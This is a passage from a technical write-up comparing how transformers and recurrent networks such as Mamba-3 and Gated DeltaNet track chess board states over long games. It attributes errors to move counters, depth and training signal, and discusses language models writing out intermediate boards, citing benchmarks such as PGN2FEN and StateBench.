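| Plies | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| 80–100 | 89.75 | 86.50 | 96.01 | 95.07 |
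| 160–180 | 79.95 | 80.17 | 88.99 | 86.80 |
| 240–260 | 72.82 | 82.01 | 88.26 | 13.23 |
| 320–340 | 37.61 | 34.53 | 46.44 | 1.25 |
| 400–420 | 0.04 | 14.34 | 20.74 | 0.00 |
| 500–520 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The recurrent networks reach zero, as the transformer does, and Gated DeltaNet collapses well before the transformer. Recurrent networks take more sequential steps as the game gets longer, so they must be failing for some reason other than limited depth. That reason could also affect the transformer, so its failure may not be due to a lack of layers.

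One candidate is the move counters. The networks output each counter as two bytes, and each byte is a choice among 256 separate labels. The format doesn't indicate that 205 follows 204, so a network can learn to output 205 only from training games that reach move 205, after more than 400 plies. Few human games last that long, and fewer still would reach ply 510, when the first byte of the move number changes from 0 to 1.

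Over all positions in the full random games, the six-layer transformer got the board right 81.3 per cent of the time and the counters 84.9 per cent. In about 8 per cent of positions, only the counters were wrong, and these positions made up 30 per cent of its failures. For Gated DeltaNet, errors in the counters alone made up about two-thirds of failures. Between plies 240 and 260, Gated DeltaNet got about one label in 75 wrong on average, yet only 13 per cent of its states were exactly right. This would be expected if it usually got the board right but the move number wrong.

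The published share of correct labels also shows roughly how many errors the counters can explain at each stage. Before ply 510, only two of the four counter bytes ever change, so rare counter values should cause at most two wrong labels per position. Between plies 400 and 420, the transformer averaged three wrong labels, so on average at least one must have had another cause, most likely an error in the content of a square. Mamba-3 averaged only 1.2 wrong labels at that stage and SLiCE 1.5.

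Between plies 500 and 520, a third counter byte comes into use. The recurrent networks averaged between 2.1 and 2.9 wrong labels, so counters alone could explain why none of their states was exactly right. The transformer averaged 4.9, so rare counter values could explain most of the recurrent networks' final collapse but only part of the transformer's. A direct test would score the board alone at each stage, or train the networks on human games with the counters starting from random values.

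The transformer's remaining errors could come from too little depth, since the few pieces left in a long random game may each have made dozens of moves. They could also come from its rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens, because distances as long as 400 plies were rare in the human games used for training. Both problems get worse as a game goes on, so the decline with length doesn't show how much each contributes.

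The earlier errors are harder to attribute to counters, because many human games last 80 to 100 plies. The transformer gets about one state in ten wrong at that stage of a random game. SLiCE does slightly worse, even though it doesn't have the transformer's depth limit. Unfamiliar positions or limited capacity may therefore matter more here than the number of layers.

### Training on boards and training on moves

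The networks in *Chess-World-Model* were corrected for every wrong square after every ply, whereas OthelloGPT and most chess models learn only from the next move. If a model trained only on moves misplaces a rook that will stay in its corner for another 20 moves, the error may have little effect on its predictions, and training does little to correct it. The study therefore shows what a shallow transformer can learn, which may be more than it learns from move prediction.

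This helps interpret imperfect probe results. The probe on Karvonen's eight-layer chess model may have misclassified at least one square on nearly half of all boards, while a six-layer transformer trained on boards makes almost no mistakes in human games. The comparison is loose because Karvonen's model took standard notation as input one character at a time, but it suggests that the errors came more from training than from depth.

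More data can reduce the difference between the two kinds of training, just as it removed the benefit of adding piece types in Toshniwal and colleagues' experiments.

### Writing the board down after each move

If a language model writes out the board after each move, it needs only enough depth to apply the next move, however long the game is.

The method has two drawbacks. If the model writes out all 64 squares after each ply, a 100-ply game requires 6,400 entries. Mistakes also carry over from one board to the next. If the model applies each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it will get through 80 plies without an error in about 92 per cent of games, and through 300 plies in about 74 per cent.

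The intermediate boards have to come before the answer, because a model that writes only the final board must work out its first squares directly from the whole list of moves. Two benchmarks test general language models on this final position. Walker and Lyons describe Cooper's *PGN2FEN* (2025) as a test of whether a model can reconstruct it exactly from the moves. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the legal continuations from the model's position with those from the true one, so an error that rules out many legal moves counts for more than one that barely changes them.

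Harang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reconstructed positions less well as games got longer. Limited depth could explain this decline, but longer games also contain more unfamiliar positions and more moves for the model to misread. The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, which may partly explain a low result.

More recent models still have trouble with long sequences of updates. On StateBench, researchers asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna for the final values of the variables. All four did well when each update assigned a fixed value, but their accuracy fell to chance on inputs between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long when updates added to old values or swapped variables.

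The sequential steps involved help explain the difference between the tasks. With fixed values, a model has to find only the last assignment to each variable, whereas with additions and swaps, every earlier update can affect the result. A model can handle additions in parallel by collecting all the amounts and summing them, but it must not miss any.

Written steps help only if the model records the intermediate states and copies them accurately, so the failures don't show that such steps are useless. In tasks this long, even rare mistakes add up. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per update, only about 37 per cent of sequences would be free of errors after 1,000 updates. A model could therefore have all the sequential steps it needs and still give the wrong final state most of the time.
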